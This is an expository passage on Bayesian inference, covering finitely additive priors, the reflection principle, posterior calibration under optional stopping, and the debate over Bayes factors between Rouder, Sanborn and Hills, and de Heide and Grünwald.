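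A Poisson count, the standard model for the number of random events in a fixed period, shows where the missing probability goes. Suppose that under $B$ the mean count $\lambda$ is 1, while under $A$ it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some large $M$. Since

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda}\frac{\lambda^n}{n!}\,d\lambda=1$$

for every $n$, each count well below $M$ has a probability of about $1/M$ under $A$. With $M=1{,}000$ and even prior odds, a count of 3 gives $B$ a posterior of 0.984, and a count of 10 gives it about 0.0001. Counts up to 5 favour $B$, and larger ones favour $A$. The observer rarely makes a mistake, because under $A$ the count is 5 or less only about 6 times in 1,000.

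As $M$ grows to $10^9$, the dividing line rises from 5 to 11, and a count of 10 favours $B$ by 100 to 1. Under $A$, counts of 11 or less occur about 12 times in a billion, so she makes even fewer mistakes, and her posterior for $B$ still averages 1/2. In the limit, every count is below the dividing line and favours $B$. The half of the probability that belongs to $A$ has moved beyond every finite count, where no observation can fall. The martingale property holds for each proper prior in the sequence but fails in the limit.

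### Paying not to look

Good's theorem that free evidence never lowers expected utility also fails here. Suppose someone offers the observer a bet that wins 3 if $A$ is true and loses 1 if $B$ is true. If she gives $A$ and $B$ equal probability, the bet is worth $\tfrac12\cdot3-\tfrac12\cdot1=1$ to her. But she knows that if she looks at the screen first, she will become certain of $B$ whatever it shows, refuse the bet and get 0. By her present probabilities, looking lowers her expected winnings by 1, so she would pay up to 1 to keep the screen covered.

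Good's proof calculates an act's expected utility by summing contributions from each possible result. For the bet, the number $n$ contributes $\tfrac12\cdot0\cdot3-\tfrac12\cdot2^{-n}$, which is negative for every $n$. These contributions sum to $-\tfrac12$, although the bet is worth $+1$, because each $n$ has probability 0 under $A$ and so the winnings under $A$ add nothing to the sum. With countable additivity, the sum would equal the bet's value and she would have no reason to avoid the evidence.

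An opponent could exploit her. She would pay 50 today for a ticket worth 100 if $A$ is true. Once the number is on the screen, she would sell the ticket back for a penny. She loses nearly 50 in every case, although each trade looks acceptable to her when she makes it.

### Replies

De Finetti was untroubled. He wrote that such surprises are inevitable when one passes from the finite to the infinite, and seem paradoxical only until one gets used to them. He pointed out that the observer can do well by choosing a cut-off $k$ in advance and betting on $B$ if the number is at most $k$ and on $A$ if it is greater. In the bet above, where refusing takes the place of betting on $B$, accepting only when the number exceeds $k$ is worth $\tfrac32-2^{-(k+1)}$, which is more than the 1 she gets without looking, so the screen is useful after all. A higher cut-off is always better, so there is no best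 one. But Howson objects that the strategy does not remove the conflict, because once she has seen the number 5,000, betting on $B$ is still the better choice under her conditional probabilities.

One response is to question conditionalization, the rule of adopting one's conditional probability as the new probability once the evidence is in. Howson (2014), in *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation*, argued that the example is not a paradox but shows that this rule cannot hold in general when probabilities are only finitely additive.

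Goldstein's *Avoiding foregone conclusions* (2001) treats the paradox geometrically and offers a foundational resolution. His starting point on belief change, set out in the lecture slides *Temporal coherence*, is that a conditional probability is a betting rate today for a bet that is called off if the condition fails. He sees no obvious link between that rate and what a person will believe after learning that the condition holds, since she may have had new insights by then. To connect present and future beliefs, he proposes the temporal sure preference principle: if you know now that at some later time you will not strictly prefer one penalty to another, you should not strictly prefer it now.

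The principle leads back to the martingale property without assuming conditionalization. Let $Z$ be an uncertain quantity and $E_t(Z)$ the estimate you will have at time $t$, where the penalty for an estimate is its squared error. At time $t$ you will prefer your own estimate to any other number you then know, including $E_t(Z)+c$ for a constant $c$. By the principle you must not now expect $E_t(Z)+c$ to do better, so

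$$E\big[(Z-E_t(Z))^2\big]\le E\big[(Z-E_t(Z)-c)^2\big]\quad\text{for every }c .$$

Expanding the right side shows that this is possible only if $E[Z-E_t(Z)]=0$, so your present estimate must equal your expected future one. In Dubins's example, someone who gives $B$ probability 1/2 therefore cannot also plan to be certain of $B$ after every possible number. She must give up either her prior or her plan to conditionalize. Goldstein regards the principle as a weak and testable condition that will often seem reasonable, not as a requirement of rationality. Someone who expects her later judgement to be worse than her present one has a reason to reject it.

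By 2024 Howson had changed his mind and called giving up conditionalization a strategy of despair, since Bayesians learn from experience by that rule. He proposed instead to restrict the prior so that if each of countably many propositions has probability one, their conjunction does too. In Dubins's example, "if the number is $n$, then $A$ is false" has probability one for every $n$, so under Howson's restriction the conjunction of these conditionals also has probability one. Since some number must appear, $A$ then has probability zero, which contradicts the prior of 1/2. The restriction is strictly weaker than countable additivity, but it also rules out de Finetti's lottery, in which "ticket $n$ loses" has probability one for every $n$ and yet some ticket wins. Howson is willing to give up the lottery because, whatever number one names in it, the winning ticket is certain to be higher.

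Howson left open whether to adopt countable additivity. One argument for it is that anyone who gives every ticket in an infinite lottery probability zero faces a sure loss, because an opponent can back all the tickets at no cost and is certain to collect. De Finetti replied that this takes infinitely many bets, and he counted a person as coherent if no finite set of bets could guarantee a loss. Savage's axioms yield only finite additivity unless one adds a separate continuity assumption, so his comparison with a perpetual-motion machine depends on an assumption that his theory of probability leaves out.

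Some statisticians still have reasons to use finitely additive priors. *What finite-additivity can add to decision theory* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2019) shows that allowing them, in the prior and in randomized decisions, gives very general versions of two central results. A complete class theorem identifies a set of decision rules such that, for any rule outside the set, some rule inside it is at least as good. A minimax theorem concerns the rule with the smallest worst-case expected loss. For losses that are bounded below, both theorems hold without special assumptions about the parameters, the data or the available actions. But a statistician who uses such priors cannot assume that her expected posterior equals her prior, and has to check this for each experiment.

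## Reporting the highest point: moments that are not stopping times

With an ordinary, countably additive prior, the posterior is calibrated at every stopping time, but it need not be calibrated at a moment that someone picks afterwards. Suppose an experimenter starts from even odds, keeps drawing forever from one of the two original urns, and tells a listener only the highest value that the posterior for the mostly red urn ever reached.

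If the urn is mostly red, the lead of red over black grows without limit and the posterior climbs towards 1, so she reports 1. If the urn is mostly black, red ever leads by $k$ with probability $3^{-k}$, so its greatest lead is exactly $k$ with probability $3^{-k}-3^{-(k+1)}=\tfrac23\,3^{-k}$. The posterior at that lead is $3^k/(1+3^k)$, and the report then averages

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\tfrac23\,3^{-k}\cdot\frac{3^k}{1+3^k}=\tfrac23\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac1{10}+\tfrac1{28}+\cdots\right)\approx0.603 .$$

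Over both urns the average is $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot0.603\approx0.80$, although the prior was 1/2 and the experimenter computed every posterior correctly.

The bound on persistence limits how far this can go. From a prior of $p$, the chance of ever reaching $q$ is at most $p/q$. Adding up these chances over all $q$ gives

$$E[\text{highest posterior}]\le p+\int_p^1\frac pq\,dq=p\left(1+\log\frac1p\right).$$

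For a prior of 1/2, this limit is 0.85. The average for the urns is slightly lower because their posterior moves in jumps. For a prior of 1/100, the highest posterior can average up to 0.056, more than five times the prior.

### Why the proof of calibration fails

The proof of calibration splits an event by the time at which the experimenter stops, so the record up to draw $t$ must determine whether she stopped at $t$. Whether the posterior peaked at draw $t$ depends on later draws. Suppose red has just taken a lead of three for the first time. The probability that red never leads by four is 2/3 if the urn is mostly black and 0 if it is mostly red. Learning that this was the peak therefore reduces the odds that the urn is mostly red from 27 to 1 to zero.

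Partway through the series, an observer can still estimate the chance that the peak has passed. *p-value peeking and estimating extrema* (2020) shows that if a test martingale stands at $L_t$ and its highest value so far is $S_t$, then under the null hypothesis it will return to $S_t$ with probability at most $L_t/S_t$. In the urn example, the probability equals this bound. If red once led by three and the colours are now level, the likelihood ratio has fallen from 27 to 1. If the urn is mostly black, red will lead by three again with probability 1/27.

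### What the listener should believe

A listener who knows the reporting rule can treat the report as his data. In the endless series, the mostly red urn always produces a report of 1, so if the report is any lower, the urn must be mostly black. Even a report of 27/28 should therefore lower his probability for the mostly red urn to zero.

The correction is smaller for shorter series. Suppose the experimenter draws three balls and reports the highest posterior along the way, including the prior of 1/2. The table shows how often each report occurs, on average, in 128 repetitions, 64 with each urn.

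| Highest posterior | Mostly red urn | Mostly black urn | What the listener should believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27/28 | 27 | 1 | 27/28 |
| 9/10 | 9 | 3 | 3/4 |
| 3/4 | 21 | 15 | 7/12 |
| 1/2 | 7 | 45 | 7/52 |

The report of 9/10 can come only from the record red, red, black, so the listener can infer that the third ball was black, and his probability should be 3/4. The reports average 0.71, while his corrected probabilities average 1/2. His posterior is a martingale as long as he conditions on what he actually learned, that 9/10 was the highest value.

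The correction depends on the length of the series. If the highest posterior is 27/28, the probability that the urn is mostly red is 27/28 after three draws but only 0.30 after twenty, because such an urn would usually have taken the posterior higher by then. The correction also depends on the reporting rule, which the listener may not know. If he thinks the experimenter is equally likely to report the latest posterior or the highest one, a report of 3/4 after three draws should lead him to a probability of 2/3.

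Test martingales need a similar correction. If the urn is mostly black, the average of the highest likelihood ratio is infinite, since each possible lead $k$ contributes $\tfrac23\,3^{-k}\cdot3^k=\tfrac23$ to the sum. Shafer, Shen and colleagues (2009), in *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values*, describe quoting the greatest value so far as exaggerating the evidence, and they show how to shrink it to an honest figure. *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024) calls the functions that do this adjusters. An adjuster is an increasing function $A$ with

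$$\int_1^\infty\frac{A(m)}{m^2}\,dm\le1 .$$

Under the null hypothesis, the maximum reaches $m$ with probability at most $1/m$, so the integral is the largest average that $A$ of the maximum can have. One adjuster is $A(m)=\sqrt m/2$, which turns a highest likelihood ratio of 27 into 2.6, and one of 10,000 into 50. The adjusted figure can never fall as the data come in, so, as *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) points out, an experimenter who uses it never regrets collecting more evidence. The drawback is that the adjusted figure is much smaller than the maximum itself. The guarantee also covers only the null hypothesis, so it limits false alarms from the mostly black urn but doesn't give the listener a posterior.

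### Stopping on private knowledge

An experimenter can also mislead a listener while stopping in real time, if she decides on the basis of something he cannot see. Let $x$ be the balls drawn and let $\tau=n$ mean that she stopped after draw $n$. Bayes' rule, as Hendriksen and colleagues apply it in deriving the stopping rule principle, gives

$$\frac{P(H_1\mid x,\tau=n)}{P(H_0\mid x,\tau=n)}=\frac{P(\tau=n\mid x,H_1)}{P(\tau=n\mid x,H_0)}\times\frac{P(H_1\mid x)}{P(H_0\mid x)} .$$

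The stopping rule does not affect the posterior when $P(\tau=n\mid x,H_1)=P(\tau=n\mid x,H_0)$. If the balls drawn alone determine whether she stops, both probabilities are 1. The probabilities differ if her decision also depends on private knowledge about the urn.

Suppose she has looked into the urn and wants the listener to believe that it is mostly red. The first two balls are red, which puts the posterior at 9/10. She stops now with probability 1/5 if the urn is mostly red, and with probability 4/5 if it is mostly black, because further draws would then probably lower the posterior. If she stops, a listener who knows these probabilities should divide the odds by 4, from 9 to 1 down to 9 to 4, which gives a probability of 9/13, or about 0.69. If she continues, he should multiply the odds by 4, which gives 36/37.

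A hidden reason for stopping is harmless if it is independent of which hypothesis is true. Hendriksen and colleagues give this condition for stopping rules that contain an unknown quantity, such as the experimenter's patience or budget. A budget set before anyone saw the urn meets the condition. If a sponsor raised the budget after a promising pilot study, the condition fails unless the listener also sees the pilot data.

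### Conservation of expected evidence

Before the listener learns whether she will stop, he thinks the probability that she will is $0.9\cdot\tfrac15+0.1\cdot\tfrac45=0.26$. His next probability that the urn is mostly red therefore averages $0.26\cdot\tfrac9{13}+0.74\cdot\tfrac{36}{37}=0.9$, the same as his present one, so if her stopping lowers it, her carrying on must raise it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky named this balance in the essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. For a hypothesis $H$ and a possible observation $E$,

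$$P(H)=P(H\mid E)\,P(E)+P(H\mid\text{not }E)\,P(\text{not }E),$$

so $E$ and its absence cannot both raise the probability of $H$. His example comes from Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described the reasoning of the courts. An evil life proved a woman guilty, and so did a good one, because witches pretend to be virtuous. Fear in prison proved her guilt, and so did calm. Anyone who followed a single trial heard only one side of each dilemma. Spee had attended many and saw that every possible answer counted against the accused.

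The balance holds on average, so a person can still think her confidence will probably rise. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025), in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, give an example in which an analyst compares the hypothesis that a success rate is exactly 1/2 with the hypothesis that it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After five successes in a row, the probability of the second hypothesis has risen from 0.5 to 0.84. The analyst thinks another success has a probability of 0.80, and that success would raise the figure to 0.90. A failure is less likely but would cause a larger change, to 0.60, so the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.84.

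Yudkowsky concludes that nobody can legitimately expect a plan to raise their own confidence in a fixed proposition on average. This is true of someone who conditions on everything they learn, including how the evidence reached them. But a persuader who reports only peaks can still plan to raise the average confidence of a listener who takes those reports at face value.

### The reflection principle

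Philosophers usually put the requirement in terms of a person's opinions about her own future opinions. Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle of 1984 says that for any proposition $X$, future time $t$ and number $x$,

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(X\mid P_t(X)=x\big)=x .$$

Under van Fraassen's principle, if you learned only that you would give $X$ a probability of 0.7 next Tuesday, you should give it 0.7 now. Spohn (2023) limits the principle to propositions about the world, excluding those about one's own beliefs. Averaging over the possible future probabilities shows that the present probability equals the expected future one. Goldstein derived this averaged form from his temporal sure preference principle. It is weaker than van Fraassen's principle. A person whose probability for $X$ will move from 1/2 to either 3/4 or 1/4 on the toss of an irrelevant fair coin satisfies the averaged form. But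 she violates van Fraassen's principle, because her present probability for $X$, given that she will end up at 3/4, is still 1/2.

One argument for reflection is that anyone who plans to violate it is open to a sure loss. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, describe a person who gives a fair coin a 1/2 probability of landing heads. She knows that tomorrow she will be certain of heads if it lands heads, but will stay at 1/2 if it lands tails, so her expected future probability is 3/4. Today a bookmaker gives her 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads. Tomorrow, if she is still at 1/2, he sells her two such tickets for 50 cents each. She loses 50 cents either way, because after heads she owes him a dollar on the first ticket, and after tails she has spent a dollar on two worthless ones.

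The value of information gives another argument. Simon Huttegger proved in 2014 a converse of Good's theorem on free evidence: a person who always knows her own probabilities, and would leave every decision to her later self, must satisfy reflection. In the earlier example, a person's belief follows an irrelevant coin. When her probability for $X$ reaches 3/4, she will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if $X$ is true. At her current probability that ticket is worth 50 cents, so she would rather not let her later self choose.

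Huttegger has also defended reflection by appeal to accuracy. Let $r$ be the present probability of $X$ given that the future probability will be $q$. If the penalty for announcing a number $c$ is its squared distance from the truth (1 if $X$ is true and 0 if not), the expected penalty in that case is

$$r(1-r)+(r-c)^2 ,$$

which is smallest at $c=r$. Someone who expects her future opinion to be at least as accurate as any correction she could now plan to make to it must therefore have $q=r$. For the irrelevant coin, $q=3/4$ and $r=1/2$, and announcing 3/4 instead of 1/2 raises the expected penalty from 0.25 to 0.3125.

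*Generalized Learning and Conditional Expectation* (2022) extends the arguments from coherence and the value of information to general probability spaces. It concludes that these arguments, along with the accuracy argument, support the thesis that reflection and martingale principles govern rational learning. *Superconditioning* (2024) shows that a shift from a prior to a set of possible posteriors can be represented as conditioning exactly when a generalized form of reflection holds. The propositions conditioned on may be formal devices that the person has never considered.

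The arguments from value and accuracy work only if she regards her later opinion as worth following, and a person may have good reason not to. The betting argument has a different weakness, according to Michael Rescorla's *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016). He argues that the sure loss depends on her being infallible about her own probabilities, which nobody has reason to assume. Without that assumption, someone who updates by conditionalization faces no sure loss even if they violate reflection, but someone who follows any other updating rule still does.

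### When "later" is not a stopping time

Reflection can fail even for someone who remembers everything and updates correctly, if "later" stands for a moment she will not recognize. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2004) made this point in *Stopping to Reflect*, a reply to Frank Arntzenius, who had presented a series of examples as problems for combining conditionalization with reflection. In their set-up, the agent's information forms a filtration and she conditionalizes between now and later, but when later arrives, she gives "this is later" a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Schervish and colleagues hold that rationality requires neither conditionalization nor reflection.

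The three-ball experiment fits this description if "later" is the moment at which the posterior first reaches its highest value. After two red balls the experimenter's probability is 9/10, but she cannot yet tell whether this is the peak. It will be if the next ball is black, which she thinks has a 30 percent chance of happening. Before the first draw her probability is 1/2, but her probability at the peak averages 0.71. If someone told her before the first draw that the peak would be 9/10, her probability should become 3/4.

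A puzzle that Alan Hájek published in 2005 has the same structure. A cable installer will arrive at some time between 8 am and 4 pm, with every moment equally likely, and you give "he comes by noon" a probability of 1/2. Your probability will drop below 1/2 as soon as any time passes without him, and you know this at 8 am. Kierland, Monton and Ruhmkorff (2008), in *Avoiding Certain Frustration, Reflection, and the Cable Guy Paradox*, show that no problem arises at any fixed time. At 10 am, for example, there is a 1/4 chance that he has already come, in which case your probability is 1. Otherwise it is 1/3, so the average is $\tfrac14\cdot1+\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac12$. Your probability just before he arrives averages only about 0.15, but you can't recognize that moment while you are waiting for him.

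Kierland and colleagues conclude that reflection doesn't have to specify a time. They propose that your present probability for $X$, given that your probability for $X$ will equal $x$ at some time, should be $x$. For the urns this follows from calibration, because the first moment at which the posterior equals $x$ is a stopping time. The posterior reaches 3/4 with certainty if the urn is mostly red and with probability 1/3 if it is mostly black, so given that it ever reaches 3/4, the urn is mostly red with probability $1/(1+\tfrac13)=\tfrac34$. The proposal does not extend to "your probability will at some time be below 1/2". In the cable installer case, that is certain even though the present probability is 1/2, and there is no first moment at which your probability is below 1/2 and you could stop.

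### Forgetting

Reflection also fails for anyone who expects to lose information. The experimenter who remembers only the latest ball expects her probability to fall from 3/4 to 9/16, but she has no reason to lower it today. William Talbott raised cases of forgetting as objections to van Fraassen in 1991. In one version, van Fraassen has just eaten a croissant for breakfast, which he rarely does, and knows that he will not remember it in a year. If he will then think it improbable that he ate one this morning, reflection requires him to doubt it now. Van Fraassen replied that in a year he would have opinions about how often he used to eat croissants, but none about this particular morning. That reply does not apply to the forgetful experimenter, because she will have a definite probability for the urn after every draw.

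A more general response treats one's future self as a possible expert, to be followed only when she knows more and reasons just as well. This fits Hedden's argument in *Time-Slice Rationality* that, for judging rationality, the relation between two moments of one person's life is not importantly different from the relation between two people. Hedden rejects both reflection and conditionalization as requirements. In *Distorted Reflection*, by contrast, R. A. Briggs treats as binding norms that link an agent's earlier beliefs, new information and later beliefs. On either view, a person may discount an opinion she expects to hold after forgetting what she knows now.

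### Ambiguous evidence

Kevin Dorst argues that rational people can violate reflection without forgetting anything if their evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it leaves them unsure what they ought to think. For example, suppose someone is looking for a word that fits a row of letters. If she finds one, she knows that a word exists, but if she doesn't, she may be unsure how much less confident she should be that there is one.

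In the coin example, Zollman and Dorst suppose that after tails the person stays at 1/2 because she does not know her own state of mind. She thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the coin landed heads and she is already certain of it. Her expected future probability of heads is still 3/4, but she would gladly leave any decision to her later self, who will either believe what she believes today or be certain and right. She could restore reflection by staying at 1/2 after heads as well, but that would throw away information without improving any decision. So free information can still have value where reflection fails, if we allow people to be unsure of their own beliefs.

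An obvious reply is that she should notice she isn't certain of heads and infer tails. Zollman and Dorst accept much of this. If she knows that she acts reliably on her probabilities, she can work out that the coin landed tails the moment she prices heads at 50 cents. Either she draws that conclusion and the violation disappears as soon as she acts, or she ignores it and the bookmaker can take her 50 cents. She is safe from a bookmaker who has to fix all his offers in advance, but someone who knows her own probabilities and still plans to violate reflection loses even to him.

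The violation can last only if people's actions are an imperfect guide to their beliefs. In one model from cognitive science, people imagine a few cases, each favourable with a probability equal to their degree of belief, and act on the share that are favourable. A person who sees herself accept an even bet on heads may then be 60 percent confident of heads, or she may be 40 percent confident and have imagined an unrepresentative few cases. Zollman and Dorst leave open what coherence should mean for such a person, since no series of bets is certain to ruin someone whose responses are partly random.

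If Dorst is right about these cases, Yudkowsky's ban on plans that raise expected confidence has exceptions, because a person could raise hers by searching for evidence that is plain when it favours her hypothesis and ambiguous when it doesn't. Requiring her to stop at a proper stopping time would not prevent this, because her expected probability at a fixed time, tomorrow, already differs from her probability today.

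## Rouder's simulations: reading Bayes factors after optional stopping

In 2013 and 2014, psychologists argued about whether optional stopping distorts Bayes factors even when the experimenter follows a proper stopping rule and reports all her data. Optional stopping is common in their field. Sanborn and Hills, in *The Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests*, cite a survey in which 58 percent of researchers admitted to collecting more data after checking whether a result was significant, and 22 percent to stopping early because they had found the result they were looking for. Some psychologists recommended Bayes factors as the remedy.

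Yu and colleagues simulated several stopping rules and found that each changed the distribution of Bayes factors differently. They concluded that nobody can interpret a Bayes factor calculated from old data if the original researcher might have stopped because of the data. This would have undermined published work by Jeffrey Rouder and others, who had reanalysed other people's experiments without knowing why data collection had stopped.

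Sanborn and Hills accepted that the Bayesian interpretation is correct under any stopping rule, but asked how often an experimenter who wants a particular result can get it. Kerridge's bound limits the experimenter's chance of reaching a Bayes factor of $k$ for a false hypothesis to at most $1/k$, but it assumes that one of the two hypotheses is true and that the true one is simple. Sanborn and Hills argued that psychological experiments rarely satisfy both assumptions.

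Their first example uses the same probabilities as Savage's urns. One hypothesis is that a coin lands heads with probability 3/4, and the other is that the probability is 1/4. Suppose the true probability is 0.55, so neither hypothesis is true but the first is closer. An experimenter who prefers the second hypothesis and wants odds of 10 to 1 needs tails to lead by three. If she is willing to flip forever, her chance of success is $(0.45/0.55)^3$, or 55 percent, whereas one would expect at most 10 percent from Kerridge's bound. If the coin is fair and she may stop at any time from the 20th flip to the 200th, she has a better than even chance of getting odds of 100 to 1 for whichever hypothesis she prefers.

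The other example compares the hypothesis that the coin is fair to the hypothesis that its bias is unknown and every value is equally likely. If the true probability of heads is 0.55 and the limit is 200 flips, an experimenter hoping for strong evidence of fairness succeeds more often than one hoping for strong evidence of bias. This is the problem Cox raised about a mean close to zero. Some statisticians reply that such a small effect has no practical importance. Sanborn and Hills answer that some tiny effects matter greatly to theory, such as an ability to predict the future that worked once in a billion trials.

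### Rouder's reply

Rouder (2014), in *Optional stopping*, replied with simulations of his own. The observations were normal with standard deviation 1, and their mean was 0 under $H_0$ and 0.4 under $H_1$. After $n$ observations with average $\bar x$, the likelihood ratio is

$$L_n=\exp\!\big(0.4\,n\,(\bar x-0.2)\big),$$

which also gives the posterior odds when the prior odds are even. Rouder first simulated 20,000 experiments under each hypothesis, with ten observations in each experiment, and sorted them into narrow bins by their posterior odds. The bin for odds of about 3.5 to 1 in favour of the null held 3,072 experiments from the null and 858 from the alternative. That is a ratio of 3.6 to 1, about half a standard error from the expected value.

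He then let each experiment run until the odds reached 10 to 1 in either direction, or until it had 25 observations. About 58 percent of the experiments reached 10 to 1. The histogram of posterior odds now had a clump at each threshold, the kind of change that Yu and colleagues had called a distortion. But in every bin, the ratio of experiments from the two hypotheses still matched the posterior odds, up to simulation error. The match also held when $H_1$ was composite and Rouder drew a new mean from a standard normal distribution for each experiment.

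The posterior odds stayed calibrated even when the experimenter stopped on a p-value. In one simulation she stopped as soon as $p$ fell below 0.05, or at 25 observations if it never did. This raised the Type I error rate of her significance test from 5 percent to 11.5 percent. Sanborn and Hills reproduce a table in which three equally spaced tests give about the same rate and twenty give 25 percent.

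Both sides had calculated correctly, but they held different things fixed. Yu and colleagues and Sanborn and Hills fixed the true state of the world and asked which Bayes factors an experimenter would obtain. Rouder fixed the posterior odds and asked which hypothesis had produced them. The earlier table of 128 runs, in which the experimenter stops at a posterior of 3/4 or after three balls, contains the answers to both questions. The column for one urn shows how often she reaches each posterior when she draws from that urn, and the rows for one posterior show how often each urn produced it.

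Rouder thinks it is an error to judge Bayesian updating by fixing the truth, since a researcher knows her data but not the truth. This is a good answer to Yu and colleagues, who had said that the Bayes factors were uninterpretable, but a weaker one to Sanborn and Hills, who had already granted the interpretation. A journal editor may still want to know how often researchers determined to support a theory will succeed when it is false.

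Rouder also considered a case in which both hypotheses are wrong. They put the mean at 0.2 and at −0.2, but its true value is 0. An experimenter who samples until the odds favour the positive mean by 10 to 1, or until she has 80 observations, is twice as likely to reach 10 to 1 for the positive mean as for the negative one. Rouder replied that odds between two badly wrong models contain no useful information under any stopping rule. That is true, but his calibration check cannot reveal the problem, because all its data come from the two hypotheses under test.

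### Three meanings of "handling optional stopping"

Hendriksen and colleagues found that Bayesians had been using one phrase for three claims. The first is independence from the stopping rule, the principle Savage learned from Barnard. The second is calibration, which Rouder tested. The third is control of false positives through Kerridge's bound. They call the third semi-frequentist because, when the null hypothesis is composite, the bound holds only on average over the prior on its parameters.

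The identity for the posterior at a stopping time already implies calibration, but when the number of possible records is finite there is a more direct proof. Let $y$ be a record on which the experimenter stops, and let $\beta(y)=P_1(y)/P_0(y)$ be its Bayes factor. If a hypothesis is composite, $P_1$ or $P_0$ is an average over the prior within it. Take all the records on which she stops with a Bayes factor of exactly $c$. Then

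$$\frac{P_1(\beta=c)}{P_0(\beta=c)}=\frac{\sum_{y:\,\beta(y)=c}P_1(y)}{\sum_{y:\,\beta(y)=c}P_0(y)}=\frac{\sum_{y:\,\beta(y)=c}c\,P_0(y)}{\sum_{y:\,\beta(y)=c}P_0(y)}=c .$$

Each record in the group is $c$ times as probable under $H_1$ as under $H_0$, so the whole group is too. The stopping rule determines which records belong to the group but doesn't change this ratio. Multiplying $c$ by the prior odds gives the general result.

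The proof also shows where calibration could fail in practice. If $H_1$ is composite, $P_1$ is the distribution of data from an experiment whose parameter is drawn from the prior. Rouder's simulation satisfied this because he drew a new mean from the prior for each run. A real experiment has one true mean, and the true means across a field's experiments may not follow the prior its researchers use.

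Hendriksen and colleagues suggest that the right standard depends on the stakes. In exploratory work, calibration and independence from the stopping rule are useful checks that a method makes sense. For a final decision, such as whether to put a new medicine on the market, most researchers would want error rates that hold for every parameter value the null hypothesis allows.

### A default prior and a single true mean

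Many researchers use a default prior because it is convenient or has good mathematical properties, not because it describes what they believe. A common Bayesian version of the t-test gives the effect size (the mean divided by the standard deviation) a standard Cauchy prior, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. If the heights of corn plants have a standard deviation of one metre, this prior gives a new fertilizer more than one chance in twenty of raising the average height by six metres or more, which few people would bet on.

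Rouder drew his data from the prior, so de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, repeated his check with the true mean fixed. In their example, wheat grows to an average of 1 metre with the old fertilizer. The new fertilizer changes nothing under $H_0$, and under $H_1$ it raises the true average to 1.3 metres in every simulated experiment. The standard deviation is 1 metre in both cases, and the analysis still uses the Cauchy prior. With ten observations per experiment, the posterior odds were somewhat miscalibrated. The miscalibration was much worse when the experimenter stopped at odds of 10 to 1 or at 25 observations, and at early stops the odds overstated the evidence for $H_1$ on average.

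To see why, suppose the standard deviation is known to be 1 and the mean $\mu$ has a standard normal prior under $H_1$, as in the earlier calculation with a lump of probability on zero. The experimenter stops after $n$ observations with a Bayes factor of exactly 10, which requires an average $z_n$ standard errors above or below zero. If half of all experiments have a mean of 0 and the other half have one fixed mean $\mu$, the true odds of $\mu$ to 0 at such a stop are

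$$e^{-n\mu^2/2}\cosh\!\big(\mu\sqrt n\,z_n\big).$$

The hyperbolic cosine appears because averages above and below zero give the same Bayes factor, so the formula averages the two likelihood ratios.

| Stops with a Bayes factor of 10 after | True odds if the mean is 0.3 | True odds if the mean is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 observations | 2.0 | 15 |
| 5 observations | 2.6 | 20 |
| 10 observations | 4.5 | 22 |
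| 25 observations | 12 | 3.0 |

To get a Bayes factor of 10 from three observations, she needs an average of about 1.6 in either direction. Such an average is only twice as likely if the true mean is 0.3 as it is if the true mean is 0. The Bayes factor is much higher because the prior also includes means of 1 or 2, which produce such averages far more often. If we average the true odds over the whole prior, every row gives exactly 10, as the proof of calibration requires. But if effects in her field are usually about 0.3, she will stop early on results whose true odds are 2 or 3 to 1 and report them as 10 to 1.

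With a fixed sample size, all her results at 10 to 1 come from the same row, so the error follows one smooth curve. Optional stopping mixes the rows and adds early stops, where a small true effect causes the most exaggeration.

Sanborn and Hills describe a case in which averaging over the prior would correspond to averaging over actual experiments. A researcher replicates many different published studies, each many times, and uses the distribution of their true effect sizes as her prior. Kerridge's bound then holds on average across all the replications, though it can fail for the replications of any one study.

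### Priors that depend on the design

De Heide and Grünwald use "strong calibration" to mean that the posterior odds are calibrated at every fixed value of a parameter, and "prior calibration" to mean that they are calibrated only on average over the prior. They classify default priors by what can go wrong. Type I priors, which include the Cauchy and normal priors above, do not depend on the design of the experiment and give prior calibration but not strong calibration.

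Type II priors change with the sample size or some other feature of the design. One example is the g-prior, a common default in regression. Suppose an experimenter grows wheat in 20 pots, with fertilizer doses from 0.1 to 2, and wants to know how growth depends on dose. The spread of the g-prior for the slope depends on the doses. If she adds three more pots with doses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the prior becomes wider, even though choosing those doses taught her nothing about the slope.

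Under optional stopping, this leaves prior calibration undefined. Rouder's check requires drawing a slope from the prior and then simulating the growth of the wheat. But the prior depends on how many pots she will use, and that number depends on the growth. She could make the check possible by always using the prior for the largest design she has planned, say 40 pots. If she later found money for more pots, though, the prior would change again, and her earlier draws would have come from the wrong one.

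Type III priors depend on the stopping rule itself and may be improper under some rules. Jeffreys' prior for an unknown proportion $\theta$ of red balls is an example. If the number of draws is fixed in advance, the prior is proportional to $\theta^{-1/2}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}$, which is proper. If the experimenter stops at the third red ball, it is proportional to $\theta^{-1}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}$, which is improper because its integral is infinite. If the third red ball comes on the twelfth draw, her posterior mean for $\theta$ is 0.24, but the same balls would have given 0.27 if she had planned twelve draws from the start. So with this prior, Bayesian inference is not even independent of the stopping rule. De Heide and Grünwald accept that one could treat types II and III as a single type.

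The default test for two-by-two tables has a similar problem. A researcher might use it to check whether men and women vote differently. The test has four versions, depending on which totals the researcher fixed in advance. De Heide and Grünwald simulated 100 men and 100 women. Under $H_0$ half of each group voted Democrat, and under $H_1$ 45 percent of the men and 55 percent of the women did. The posterior odds were roughly right with a fixed sample, but not under optional stopping.

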